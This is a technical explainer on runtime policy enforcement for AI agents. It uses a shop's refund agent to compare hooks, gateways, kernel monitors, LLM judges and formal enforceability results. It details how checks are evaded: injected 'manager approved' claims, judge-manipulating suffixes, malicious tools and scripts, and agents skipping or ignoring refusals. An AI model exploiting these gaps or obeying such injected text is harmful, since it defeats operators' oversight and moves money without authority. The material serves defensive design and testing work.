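The list of paths may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues drew it up with two AI models, GLM-5.3 and ChatGPT 6.1-Sol, and revised it until they all agreed. Their agreement makes an obvious omission less likely but doesn't prove that the list is complete.

They then sorted existing products into the eight designs, mostly from documentation. Gateways formed the largest group, and ActPlane was the only system they found that enforces an agent's policy in the kernel. Most available products therefore cover only a narrow range of an agent's actions.

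### Do built-in file tools bypass the harness?

The table marks file operations by the harness process as bypassing the harness's own check. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's Read, Write and Edit tools as an example and argue that such operations involve no dispatch for that check to inspect.

This does not fit Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the PreToolUse event fires on every tool call except the one that ends a conversation, and a hook can select Edit and Write by name. Anthropic supplies a script that runs before those two tools and blocks changes to protected files, such as a project's `.env` file, which often holds passwords. The shop could use the same script to protect the file that contains its $500 threshold. Codex hooks can also intercept file edits. For both harnesses, the row should read "checked" for the built-in editing tools.

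The row does describe a real gap for operations that don't appear in the tool call. An Edit call includes the name of the file it will change, so a hook can check it. But a tool described as validating a patch might also delete a system file. The hook would fire and receive the patch's name, but no information about the deletion. It would be more accurate to split the row into operations that appear in the call and operations that don't.

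### What the test runs measured

All the outcomes so far come from reasoning about the designs. Toyoda and colleagues also built each design and ran 15 test actions on it, mostly with a harness called Pi. Those 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths: tool servers over HTTP, local tool servers over pipes, operations by the harness process, and direct network connections. The outcomes in the other 11 rows of the table come from reasoning alone.

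A program, not a language model, replayed the same actions in every run. This makes the designs comparable but doesn't show how often a real agent would take each path. Tracee, a separate sensor in the kernel, recorded what happened on the machine, and the framework compared those records with the decisions each check reported.

Seven of the actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, made direct connections or read credentials:

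| Design | 7 tool calls | 8 other actions |
|---|---|---|
| All tool servers through gateway, direct traffic blocked | 7 checked | 2 prevented, 6 bypassed |
| Harness permissions | 7 checked | 8 bypassed |
| ActPlane in the kernel | 7 bypassed | 7 checked, 1 bypassed |

In separate runs, the harness and the kernel product each checked seven actions, with no overlap. Based on these figures, an operator who ran both would have left only one action unchecked. This is an inference, because Toyoda and colleagues did not test that combination, but they recommend combining checks at different layers.

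ActPlane, an actual product that runs its checks in the kernel, scored far below the 13 derived for a kernel check. According to the derivation, a kernel check covers tool calls over HTTP and over pipes, but ActPlane covered neither, and it also missed one of the two direct connections. A kernel check works through hooks on particular operations, so an operation without a hook passes unexamined. Toyoda and colleagues explain this gap clearly, but they also write that the runs confirmed the derived outcomes for every design, including the kernel. The 13 is better understood as the most a kernel product could cover.

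According to the derived table, the harness checks programs that a tool call starts, but in the runs, process-starting actions bypassed it every time. Toyoda and colleagues do not count the harness's normal handling of tool calls among the four paths they exercised, so these processes presumably started outside it. The runs therefore do not test whether the harness would catch an ordinary shell command from the model.

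A second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same result as Pi with the plain gateway. For the five designs that Toyoda and colleagues compared, the counts were identical on two types of processor.

### How much a kernel check adds

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) guarantees only that its system checks every event that reaches a configured hook, which is a more limited promise than covering 13 paths. The paper's experiment concerns indirect actions, where the kernel's advantage should be greatest.

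Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects, such as a rule to run the tests before saving a version of the code. For each rule, a coding agent produced two sequences of actions that followed the rule and three that broke it. One violation used a direct tool call, one put the forbidden step in a script, and one hid it in a file that looked harmless. They then replayed the sequences under several kinds of check.

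ActPlane detected 77.2 per cent of the 114 violations, while three checks on tool calls detected between 34 and 40 per cent. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations. The checks on tool calls detected almost none of the hidden violations, because the forbidden step took place inside a program that they could not examine.

The size of the gap is largely due to the benchmark's design, in which two out of three violations are indirect. An agent that has a shell and writes its own scripts might produce a similar mix, but the shop's agent would not if it had only the payments tool. ActPlane also gave wrong outcomes on 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, compared with 24 to 28 for the checks on tool calls. It slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9 per cent and a demanding software build by at most 8.4 per cent.

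ActPlane can use one type of hook to refuse an operation before it happens, or another, called a tracepoint, to end the offending process after the operation. In the guardscope runs, ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, and there it ran with tracepoints. A kernel check that uses tracepoints this way can limit further damage, but it cannot block the operation that triggers it.

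### AgentBouncer: system calls with context

A kernel check would be more useful if it had some of the harness's information. Red Hat describes combining kernel limits on an agent's files, system calls and network access with a policy engine that checks the address, method and headers of web requests. This combination still couldn't enforce the $500 rule if the amount is in the body of the request.

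Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, go further in combining the two kinds of information. Their system protects software engineering agents. When such an agent makes a tool call, AgentBouncer works as follows:

1. The harness passes on the tool call, the tool's description and the model's stated reason for the call.
2. The tool starts, and the kernel suspends its file, process and network operations until AgentBouncer has decided on them.
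3. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision or a matching entry in a list of 60 kinds of operation that it always allows.
4. If it finds none, a language model judges whether the operation is safe and whether the task requires it.
5. AgentBouncer allows the operation or makes it fail with a permission error. The rest of the tool call can continue.

All outside network traffic has to go through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so the language model also receives each request's address and body. If a script in the agent's shell tried to send the $620 refund, the model could read the amount in the request.

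Joos and Pradel built a tool that validates a patch as advertised but also deletes a file of group passwords. This kind of tool gets past a hook because the tool call and its output both look normal. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion but let the validation finish, and the agent completed its task.

The full experiment had 340 attacks, made from 85 harmful goals and four ways of introducing them: instructions in the task description, malicious tools, malicious scripts on the machine and poisoned code repositories. Joos and Pradel combined the attacks with real programming problems and compared several defences:

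| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Drift, which compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel, which reacts after an operation | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard, a language model that judges tool calls | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
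| AgentBouncer without its language model | 0% | 8.2% |

Llama Guard stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but it did so by refusing most of the agent's legitimate work. Drift missed every attack that used a malicious tool or a poisoned repository, because the tool calls themselves contained nothing suspicious. AgentSentinel received information about operations inside the tools, but it ended processes only after those operations had happened. Twenty-four attacks still did their full damage, and 37 more did part of it.

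AgentBouncer needs a language model because a fixed list of allowed operations stopped every attack but also stopped the agent from changing source files (last row). With the model added, the average task involved 28,167 decisions, and the model made only about eight of them. The check still raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and cost an extra $0.0036.

Joos and Pradel tested only one agent, although a second language model gave a similar result, with 7.65 per cent of attacks succeeding. The language model that acts as judge can also be manipulated, because its input includes the task description and the agent's reasons, both of which an attacker may influence. Attacks that planted instructions in the task succeeded 14.1 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per cent for other attacks.

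Most of the 36 successful attacks involved operations that did not look harmful on their own, such as reading a configuration file. Others succeeded because the language model is given the name of the file a program is trying to write to, but not what the program will write. Five of 20 attacks that put malicious code in a shell's startup file got through, and Joos and Pradel suggest that giving the model the content could help in such cases. The shop would have the same problem with its file of pending refunds, because the file's name is the same whether the new line is for $20 or $8,000.

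### Testing a claim about coverage

A vendor can say its product "supports" a harness without specifying which actions the product checks. HOL's *Non-coverage contract* lists what HOL Guard, its security tool for coding agents, does not cover, and describes coverage as specific to each harness, version and event. A buyer can use such a list to decide what to test.

guardscope provides a method. Before a measurement starts, the framework sends one action that the loaded policy must refuse. The run goes ahead only if the check refuses the action and its own record of the refusal arrives in the log. Toyoda and colleagues require this because a program can be running before its enforcement works. A measurement that began too early would report actions as bypassed when the check was merely not ready.

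This readiness test still relies on what the check reports about itself. The framework later verifies every reported refusal against the records of the kernel sensor, which the product under test does not control. If the check reports that it refused a file write but the sensor recorded the write, the refusal did not stop it. When the sensor is missing, guardscope labels the results as self-reported and unverified.

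The shop can do much the same with a test account at its payment provider:

1. Switch the check off and request a $620 refund, to confirm that the refund goes through when nothing stops it.
2. Switch the check on and repeat the request without a manager's approval. The check should refuse it and log the refusal.
3. Look in the provider's records, not just the check's log, to confirm that no money moved.
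4. Repeat the request by every other route that the agent has.

Without the first step, a failure caused by a wrong account number could be mistaken for a working check. The fourth step measures coverage, because a correct refusal on the payments tool doesn't show whether the check covers the shell. The provider's records are better evidence here than a kernel sensor's, because a sensor could report a connection to the provider without showing whether it carried a refund.

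A test with a real model must also distinguish actions the check blocked from actions the model declined to attempt. HOL's *How the AI Coding Agent Runtime Security Benchmark Works* describes a test with 110 ordinary cases, which must finish without interference, and 46 protection cases. A protection case passes only if the model attempts the forbidden action and HOL Guard stops it. HOL states that this is not an independent result. The scoring rule is still sound, because otherwise a cautious model could make a broken check look perfect.

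A passed test applies to the versions tested. guardscope records the exact version of the harness, check, workload and sensor for each run so that someone else can repeat it. The shop would need to repeat its own test whenever it updates the harness or gives the agent a new tool, since either change can open a route that the check does not cover.

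## Which rules can a blocking check enforce?

Even a check that covers every route to the payment provider can enforce a rule only if it can decide at the moment of the call whether the request complies. The $500 rule is easy to enforce because the amount is in the request. To enforce the shop's limit of $1,000 per customer per day, the check also needs the customer's earlier refunds that day. Suppose a customer receives refunds of $400 and $450 in the morning and asks for another $300 in the afternoon. A check that examines each request by itself allows all three because each is below $500, even though the third brings the total to $1,150.

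### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function of four inputs:

π(*A*, *P*, *s\**, Σ) → [0, 1]

The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. For a rule like the daily limit it is always 0 or 1. The inputs are:

- *A*, the agent, with whatever the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose, owner, risk class and tools.
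- *P*, the path so far, which lists the completed steps of the current task with their inputs and outputs.
- *s\**, the proposed action, which has a type and an input but no output yet.
- Σ, the shared state, which holds facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have read which data.

If the customer asks for all three refunds in one conversation, the path contains all of them. If the customer contacts the shop three times, each conversation is a separate task with its own path, and no path shows a total above $450. The shop therefore has to keep the daily total in the shared state. It also has to read and update that total in one indivisible step. Suppose the total is $700 and two agents each propose a $200 refund at the same time. If both checks read $700 before either refund enters the record, both refunds pass and the customer receives $1,100.

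Many rules need fewer inputs. Ordinary access control uses only the agent and the type of action, so it can let the support agent issue refunds and forbid the marketing agent to do so. The $500 rule also uses the action's input. Kaptein and colleagues give further examples:

| Rule | Inputs it uses |
|---|---|
| Refuse an agent whose definition has changed since registration | Agent |
| Require a test for personal data before the agent accesses any | Path, proposed action |
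| Require human approval before a high-risk agent acts externally | Agent, path, proposed action |
| Score an external message by the most sensitive data read so far | Path, proposed action, shared state |
| Keep an agent that has read one client's deal data away from the other side | All four |

Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a short record that is updated as the agent works, so the check does not have to reread the whole path at every step. The record could include the number of steps, the highest sensitivity of any data read and whether a person has given approval.

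A rule can use only what the record includes. Their approval rule tests only whether an approval step appears somewhere in the path, so in the shop, a manager's approval of the $620 laptop refund would also clear a $5,000 refund later in the same task. The hook script described earlier avoids this by looking up approvals by customer and amount.

### Safety properties

A complete record of the past still does not make every rule enforceable. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that observe a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a policy. Such a mechanism knows the steps so far. It does not know what the program will do next, or what the program would have done in a different run. Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, a technical term for rules under which some identifiable bad thing never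 happens. A safety property meets three conditions:

1. Whether a run complies depends on that run alone, not on a comparison with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

The daily limit meets all three. The third refund breaks the limit, the customer's total is enough to show that, and nothing the agent does afterwards changes the fact that the shop paid out $1,150 that day.

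Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the monitor to the "file read" state, and it never moves back. No transition permits sending in that state, so the monitor stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

If availability means that nobody is denied a resource forever, it fails the third condition, because a user might still get access no matter how long they have waited. Schneider points out that setting a maximum waiting time turns availability into a safety property, because the violation then occurs at a definite moment.

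Rules about information flow fail the first condition. Suppose the support agent tells customers that their request "needs a manual review" only when their file contains a fraud warning. The sentence then reveals the warning, but no single conversation shows this, because the leak is a difference between conversations.

A designer can replace an unenforceable rule with a stricter one that is a safety property. For example, an agent that may not message customers after opening a file with a fraud warning cannot reveal in a message what it read there. Schneider notes that the stricter rule also forbids runs that complied with the original. In the extreme case, a rule that forbids everything enforces every safety property but makes the program useless.

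Safety properties are easy to combine. Schneider shows that when an action has to pass several monitors, together they enforce all of their policies. The shop can therefore write the $500 rule and the daily limit as separate checks, provided that a refusal from either is final. Azure SRE Agent does not meet that condition, because one hook's "allow" can override another layer's ban.

### Why a gate cannot guarantee a confirmation

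Schneider's monitors can respond to a violation only by stopping the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses monitors that can also suppress a single action while the program continues, or insert an action of their own. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

A rule might require that a confirmation to the customer eventually follow every payment. This rule is not a safety property, because an unconfirmed payment can always be confirmed later. An edit automaton enforces it by holding back each payment until the program produces the confirmation. If the confirmation never comes, the payment never goes out, so the rule still holds.

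Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks how much of this remains for AI agents whose actions are irreversible. Ray defines a gate as a check that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action before it takes effect. The gate has to meet two requirements:

- Soundness: whatever the agent proposes, the actions that go through never break the policy.
- Transparency: if the agent's proposals comply with the policy, the gate changes none of them.

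Ray's theorem covers every policy that at least one run can satisfy. A gate can enforce such a policy soundly and transparently exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's record contains enough information to determine whether the next action would break it. Edit automata can enforce more policies than such a gate can.

The confirmation rule shows why. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to decide at once. If it allows the payment, the agent may stop without sending a confirmation, so the gate is unsound. If it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an agent that was about to send the confirmation, so it is not transparent. Replacing the payment with a different action interferes in the same way, and replacing it with an equivalent payment raises the original problem again. Ray shows that random decisions do not help either.

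The same argument applies to any rule that a run can break without reaching a step after which compliance is impossible. At each step the run could still comply, so a transparent gate must allow the next action, and it ends up allowing the entire violation.

The limit exists because a refund can't be reversed. If a delay is acceptable, the shop can avoid the limit by queueing refunds and releasing each one when its confirmation is ready. This fails if the confirmation must include the payment provider's receipt number, which does not exist until the money has moved.

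A gate can also enforce a related safety property, such as "no new refund while an earlier one is unconfirmed". This limits the shop to one unconfirmed refund at a time, although that one may stay unconfirmed. A deadline helps less than Schneider's remark about waiting times might suggest. "Confirm within an hour" is a safety property, but an agent can violate it by doing nothing, which leaves the gate no action to block. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) classifies the events in a run by whether a monitor can block them, insert them, do both or only observe them. A monitor can only observe the passing of time. The shop's simplest remedy is to have the payments server send the confirmation itself, which inserts the missing action.

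According to *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), earlier researchers had noticed that soundness and transparency do not determine how far a monitor should alter a run that breaks the rule. For example, when a customer who has already received $700 asks for another $450, the shop can refuse the refund or reduce it to $300, and both responses are sound and transparent.

A daily limit per recipient is one of Ray's examples of an enforceable rule. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day, and Ray requires the day to come from a trusted clock. If the model supplied the date as an argument, the agent could get a new allowance by entering tomorrow's date.

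Ray also considers whether a program can analyse a set of rules in advance, for instance to find out whether they would ever block anything. A program can do this if the rules use counters that only go up and compare them with fixed limits. Ray proves that no program can always give the answer for a rule language with two counters that can also go down and that rules can test for zero. If the shop let cancelled refunds reduce a customer's total, Ray's guarantee that the rules can be analysed would no longer apply, but checking each refund would still take one addition and one comparison.

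### Rules that need judgment

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate has a correct answer to every question the policy depends on. That is unrealistic for "never send personal data to outsiders". A list can settle who counts as an outsider, but a message about "the customer in flat 4 who came back from hospital on Monday" may identify someone without containing a name or number. The check has to rely on a classifier or a language model that scores the message, and the operator has to choose the score at which the check blocks. Lowering that threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless messages.

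Consider an invented case. An agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 50 would send personal data to outsiders. The check misses 10 per cent of the violations and blocks 2 per cent of the compliant calls:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Compliant calls | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |

The check judges about 98 per cent of calls correctly, yet fewer than one in five of its 244 blocks is correct, because violations are so rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lower threshold cuts the misses to 2 per cent and raises the wrong blocks to 10 per cent. The check would let one violation through and wrongly block 995 calls. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a leak does compared with a blocked message, and on how the agent reacts to being blocked, which these rates don't measure.

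Ray shows that, for any given miss rate, the information available about a call sets a minimum rate of false blocks. Better information can lower that minimum, but combining several judges or adding further processing cannot if they all use the same information.

In one of Ray's experiments, judges scored 123 pairs of calls with identical actions and instructions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from the output of a tool, which an attacker might control. A judge that receives only the action cannot tell the two calls apart. When Ray also supplied the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in about 97 per cent of pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56 per cent, and one with half a billion stayed at 50 per cent, which is chance.

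Ray also measured how many harmless instructions are blocked when misses are held below a chosen rate. Twenty-three judges scored 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and 35 were malicious. With the limit on misses set at 10 per cent, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of the malicious instructions but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless ones. With the limit at 5 per cent, every judge's threshold was so low that it blocked everything.

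The small sample probably explains much of this. Each calibration used half of the 35 malicious instructions, and Ray's method in effect adds one imaginary miss as a precaution. With 18 examples, the lowest miss rate it can certify is one in 19, or 5.3 per cent, however good the judge is. The instructions also lacked the context that a real tool call would have. Such a guarantee requires many examples, and an operator with several hundred realistic examples of violations could expect a less drastic threshold.

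Judges can also be manipulated. Ray added a short suffix to the text the judges received, claiming that an administrator had already given approval. At a fixed threshold, the miss rates of eight of the 11 judges tested rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points. The support ticket with the line "a manager has already approved this refund" could therefore mislead the judge as well as the agent. An attacker can also try more than once. If a judge misses 10 per cent of violations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

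#### Adding up several uncertain judgments

An agent's action often depends on more than one uncertain fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe an agent about to ask an outside service to summarise unreleased revenue figures. The request draws on two earlier messages from the user. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of referring to a certain company's confidential business, and the second a 0.25 probability. A check that applies a threshold of 0.50 to each message clears both and allows the call.

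The policy, however, forbids the call if either message is sensitive. If the sensitivity of one message is independent of the other's, the probability that at least one is sensitive is 1 − (0.55 × 0.75), or about 0.59. If the messages are never both sensitive, it is 0.70, and if the second is sensitive only when the first is, it is 0.45. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of separate policies with a formula that gives about 0.59 here. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead compute an upper limit that holds for any correlation and compare it with the threshold. In this example the limit is at least 0.70, so the check blocks the call.

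Solko-Breslin and colleagues' guarantee depends on the classifier's error rates staying the same under attack. They state this assumption but leave others to validate it. Ray's experiment with the false approval gives reason to doubt it for any judge that reads text an attacker can influence.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google offers a check of this kind on its Gemini platform, in preview as of late 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call*, a language model compares each proposed call with rules that a legal or compliance team has written in ordinary language. It also compares the call with what the user asked for, and this second comparison is on by default. If the call fails either comparison, the system replaces the model's whole response, including the tool call, with a denial message before the response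 reaches the agent. The check runs outside the agent, for example in Google's Agent Gateway.

Google's example is a finance agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one policy says that unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at example.com, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The example has three cases:

- An email with the results to the company's controller passes.
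- The policy stops an email to an outside investor with a copy to a personal Gmail address.
- A planning document contains hidden text that tells the agent to delete the drafts in a folder called Forecasts. The comparison with the user's request stops the deletion, because the user never asked for it.

A fixed rule could handle part of this. Software can compare an address with example.com exactly, but it takes judgment to recognise unreleased results in an email that paraphrases them. A company that wanted no misses could forbid the agent to email any outside address, but this would also block all its legitimate outside mail. Such a ban would be a stricter substitute of the kind Schneider describes. The deletion is harder for a fixed rule to handle, because the same call would be correct if the user had asked for it.

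Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, wrote that the judge's verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. She recommended running the policies in a dry-run mode before enforcing them and using them alongside other controls. The judge works from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so the operator has to write down any fact that a policy depends on, such as the date of the earnings release. Google does not evaluate streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece as it generates them, so tool calls in those responses get no semantic check.

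Language-model judges can give different verdicts on the same inputs, which is a problem for audits. Kaptein and colleagues require a policy to give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision. They accommodate language-model judges by treating the call to the judge as a step in the agent's path, so that a fixed rule can act on the recorded answer. An auditor can then confirm that the rule followed the answer, but not that the judge would give the same answer again. Google's system logs the judge's verdicts and reasons, which would support this limited kind of audit.

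A dry run is better at revealing false blocks than misses. In the invented case above, a reviewer who reads all 244 blocked calls finds the 199 mistakes. The five missed violations are among the 9,756 calls the check let through, and a random sample of 200 of those calls would contain none of the five about nine times out of ten. To measure the miss rate, an operator has to plant known violations and count how many the check catches.

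### Typed tool calls and shell commands

How well a check can apply a rule also depends on the form of the action. A refund call has fields for the amount and the customer, but a shell command such as `python pay.py` contains neither.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) bases its system on this distinction. It argues that earlier monitors for agents are mostly designed for structured calls with known effects and explicit targets. But the effects of a shell command are hard to predict from its text, and running it to find out may do the damage the check was supposed to prevent.

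Their example uses three commands. A file called `servers.csv` contains a sensitive inventory, and `report.txt` contains a harmless report.

1. The agent uploads `report.txt` to an outside site.
2. It copies `servers.csv` over `report.txt`.
3. It runs the upload command from step 1 again.

A correct check has to allow the first command and refuse the third. Because the two commands are identical, no rule based only on their text can do that.

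Tether solves the problem by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It traces the command's system calls and translates them into a small set of abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that address". Every file has a sensitivity label, and a copy gets the same label as the original, so `report.txt` becomes sensitive in step 2. A proxy holds outgoing requests until they pass the policy check. If every action complies, Tether applies the changes to the real file system, and otherwise it discards them.

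Tether resembles an edit automaton because it holds effects back and releases them later, but it can hold them only while a command runs. Sistla and colleagues therefore say that Tether enforces only safety properties, so it could not guarantee an eventual confirmation either.

They replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks and compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews proposed commands:

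| Check | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as text | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Giving the language model the exact rules reduced its false blocks but did not make it apply them reliably. It sometimes allowed requests to addresses outside the policy's list, and it did not detect attacks inside scripts in either configuration. Tether's advantage did not extend to false blocks on LinuxArena, the larger benchmark, where Auto Mode with the rules wrongly blocked 1.7 per cent of harmless runs, compared with Tether's 5.0 per cent, and missed two of 145 attacks.

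Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, which excluded background processes and database queries. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so new tasks might produce more errors. They estimate that 28.2 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other require someone or something to interpret content. For example, no rule about data flows can catch an agent adding malicious code to a file that it is allowed to edit.

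Seventeen of the 74 false blocks came from commands such as `grep -r`, which searches every file in a directory, including secret ones. Tether then treats the agent as having read them. It cannot establish whether a secret influenced a later message, so it replaces the information-flow rule with a stricter safety property and blocks any message that the secret could have influenced.

The shop would gain less from Tether than a software company would. Tether's rules concern the movement of data, and Sistla and colleagues leave counts and rate limits to future work. Its proxy also decrypts secure web traffic only for simulated services, so it could not read the amount in a request to the real payment provider. A typed refund tool is the better place to check a limit on amounts, as long as the agent has no other way to pay.

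### When an argument is missing

Even a typed call may lack a field that a rule depends on, and the result is then determined by how the operator wrote the rule. Docker's *MCP policy reference* describes a gateway whose policies are written in the Cedar language. A "permit" statement allows matching requests, and a "forbid" statement refuses them. The gateway refuses any call that no permit matches, and a matching forbid overrides every permit.

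The shop could write a ban on refunds above $500 in two ways:

- As a permit: allow a refund if it has an amount and the amount is at most $500.
- As a forbid: allow all refunds, but refuse one if it has an amount and the amount is above $500.

The two versions agree whenever the amount is present:

| Refund request | Written as a permit | Written as a forbid |
|---|---|---|
| $450 | Allowed | Allowed |
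| $620 | Refused | Refused |
| No amount | Refused | Allowed |

Without an amount, neither condition is true. The gateway therefore refuses the call by default when the limit is written as a permit, but a forbid leaves the general permit free to allow it. If the payments server then treats a missing amount as a request for a full refund, the customer could receive $2,000. Docker also omits malformed or unsupported arguments before it evaluates the policy, so the amount can be missing from the evaluation even when the request contains one.

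Approvals have the same gap. Docker lets an operator mark a permit so that a matching call needs confirmation. If the shop marks a permit for refunds above $500 and has a general permit for the rest, a refund call without an amount matches only the general permit and goes through without confirmation. Whoever is using the session gives the confirmation, and that person may not be a manager.

Writing the limit as a permit is safer, but any broader permit, such as one that allows every tool on the payments server, still lets the $620 refund through. The shop can guard against both problems with a permit for refunds up to $500, a forbid for refunds above $500 and another forbid for refunds without a readable amount.

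None of these rules covers the three refunds of $400, $450 and $300. Docker gives the policy the current call's arguments and the time of the request, but not the customer's earlier refunds. The shop would have to enforce the daily limit in the payments server, which can keep the running total.

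## What happens when the caller has to ask for the check?

If the shop can't change the payments server, for example because it belongs to the payment provider, the shop can still put its two refund rules in a separate policy service and tell the agent to consult that service before every refund. This is an honour system, because the payments server processes refunds without waiting for the policy service's decision.

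The service could be an MCP tool, here called `check_refund`, that takes a customer number and an amount. If all goes well, the $620 laptop refund takes these steps:

1. The model calls `check_refund` with the customer number and the amount 620.
2. The service finds no manager's approval on file and returns "refused" with the reason.
3. The harness adds this answer to the model's text, like any other tool result.
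4. The model asks a manager, who approves the refund.
5. The model calls `check_refund` again and receives "allowed".
6. The model calls the refund tool, and the payments server pays.

The harness handles the check and the refund as unrelated tool calls, so step 6 would still work without the first five steps.

AGP's *Integration Guide*, which documents a governance system for agents, describes two options for policy checks. In the first, the agent runtime has to ask for the check, evaluating policy through MCP tools "as part of its own reasoning loop". The guide recommends this option for operators who want full transparency into the decisions. In the second, a developer wraps the code behind each tool in the policy check, and the agent calls its tools as usual.

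### Four ways the refund can go wrong

The model may not call the policy service before it acts. It might fail to follow the instruction to do so in a long conversation, or go straight to the refund tool because a support ticket contains a claim that a manager has already approved the refund. The policy service then receives no request that it could refuse, and the harness reports no error because no call has failed.

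The model may check a different refund from the one it issues. Suppose the laptop cost $480 and its extended warranty cost $140. The model checks a $480 refund, which is below the limit, and the service returns "allowed". The model then adds the warranty and refunds $620, an amount the service never checked.

The model may call the refund tool despite the refusal. After step 2, it still has access to the tool, and its input contains both the service's reason for refusing and the customer's demand for the money.

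The facts may also change between the verdict and the payment. Suppose the manager approves a refund at 10:00 and the model receives "allowed" at 10:01. The model then spends 20 minutes asking the customer which card to use. At 10:10 the warehouse reports that the returned box was empty, and the manager withdraws the approval. The model still makes the refund at 10:21, because nothing prompts it to ask again. A check inside the payments server would use the facts at 10:21. It could also check and pay in one indivisible step, which a separate policy service cannot do.

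Tying an approval to one exact refund and an expiry time helps with the warranty and the empty box, but only if the payments server requires the approval before it pays.

### Models and program code as callers

In the refund example, the model decides afresh each time whether to ask. A developer can instead write the request into the program that carries out refunds:

```
result = evaluate("issue_refund", customer, amount)
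if not result.allowed:
    return result.reason
issue_refund(customer, amount)
```

Microsoft shows the same pattern in a code example for its governance software. The function `EvaluateToolCall` returns a verdict, and an if-statement in the developer's program blocks the action by ending the procedure when the verdict is negative. If a developer deleted the `return` line from the refund code above, the program would receive the refusal and still issue the refund.

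The two kinds of caller fail in different ways:

| Failure | Model | Program code |
|---|---|---|
| Does not ask | Possible on any refund | Never on paths that contain the request, always on the others |
| Asks about a different action | May copy the amount wrongly or change its plan | Unlikely if the check and the payment use the same variables |
| Ignores the refusal | Possible on any refund | Only if the developer mishandles the verdict |
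| Acts on an old verdict | Minutes or hours may pass | Usually a very short gap, unless the refund waits in a queue |

Suppose a developer adds the request for a policy check to the shop's ordinary refund function. Later, a colleague writes a second function that refunds everyone who bought a recalled heater, but leaves out the request. Every recall refund then goes unchecked. A model instructed to check all refunds might well have requested checks for many of them.

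*Choosing interception layers* describes this limit in Agent Assembly's software, which offers checks at three layers. The layer inside the agent's program catches "anything the instrumented code path does". It adds the least delay, but the agent has to use the project's code library.

Code that never requests the check is easier to detect than a model that occasionally forgets to. One test of the recall function would show that it never requests the check. If a model skipped the check on, say, one refund in 100, a tester who tried 50 refunds would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding no lapse.

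A check can be advisory for the program but binding for the model. The policy service cannot force the refund program to obey, so it relies on the developer to make the program comply. But if the model can issue refunds only through that program, the model cannot skip the check. This protection weakens when the agent can write and run its own code, which is one reason Kaptein and colleagues classify checks inside the agent's process as "self-regulation".

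### Three packages in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source collection of packages for controlling agents' actions. Three of them have similar names and concern MCP tools, but they differ in who has to ask for the check:

| Package | Who asks | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| `agentmesh-mcp-proxy` | Nobody: tool calls pass through it | The proxy does not forward the call |
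| `mcp-trust-proxy` | The developer's code | The code has to drop the call |
| `mcp-trust-server` | The agent, by calling a tool | The agent has to comply |

According to Microsoft's *Supplemental* guide to MCP policies, the first package provides a proxy that sits between the agent and the tool server. An operator starts the proxy with the original server as an argument. For each tool call, the proxy checks the input for dangerous patterns, applies any rate limit, evaluates the policy, and forwards or denies the call. It passes all other MCP messages through unchanged. Sitting between the agent and the server doesn't help if the policy has no restrictions, and the least strict of the proxy's four ready-made policies allows every tool. Microsoft recommends that one for demonstrations and auditing, "but not for containment".

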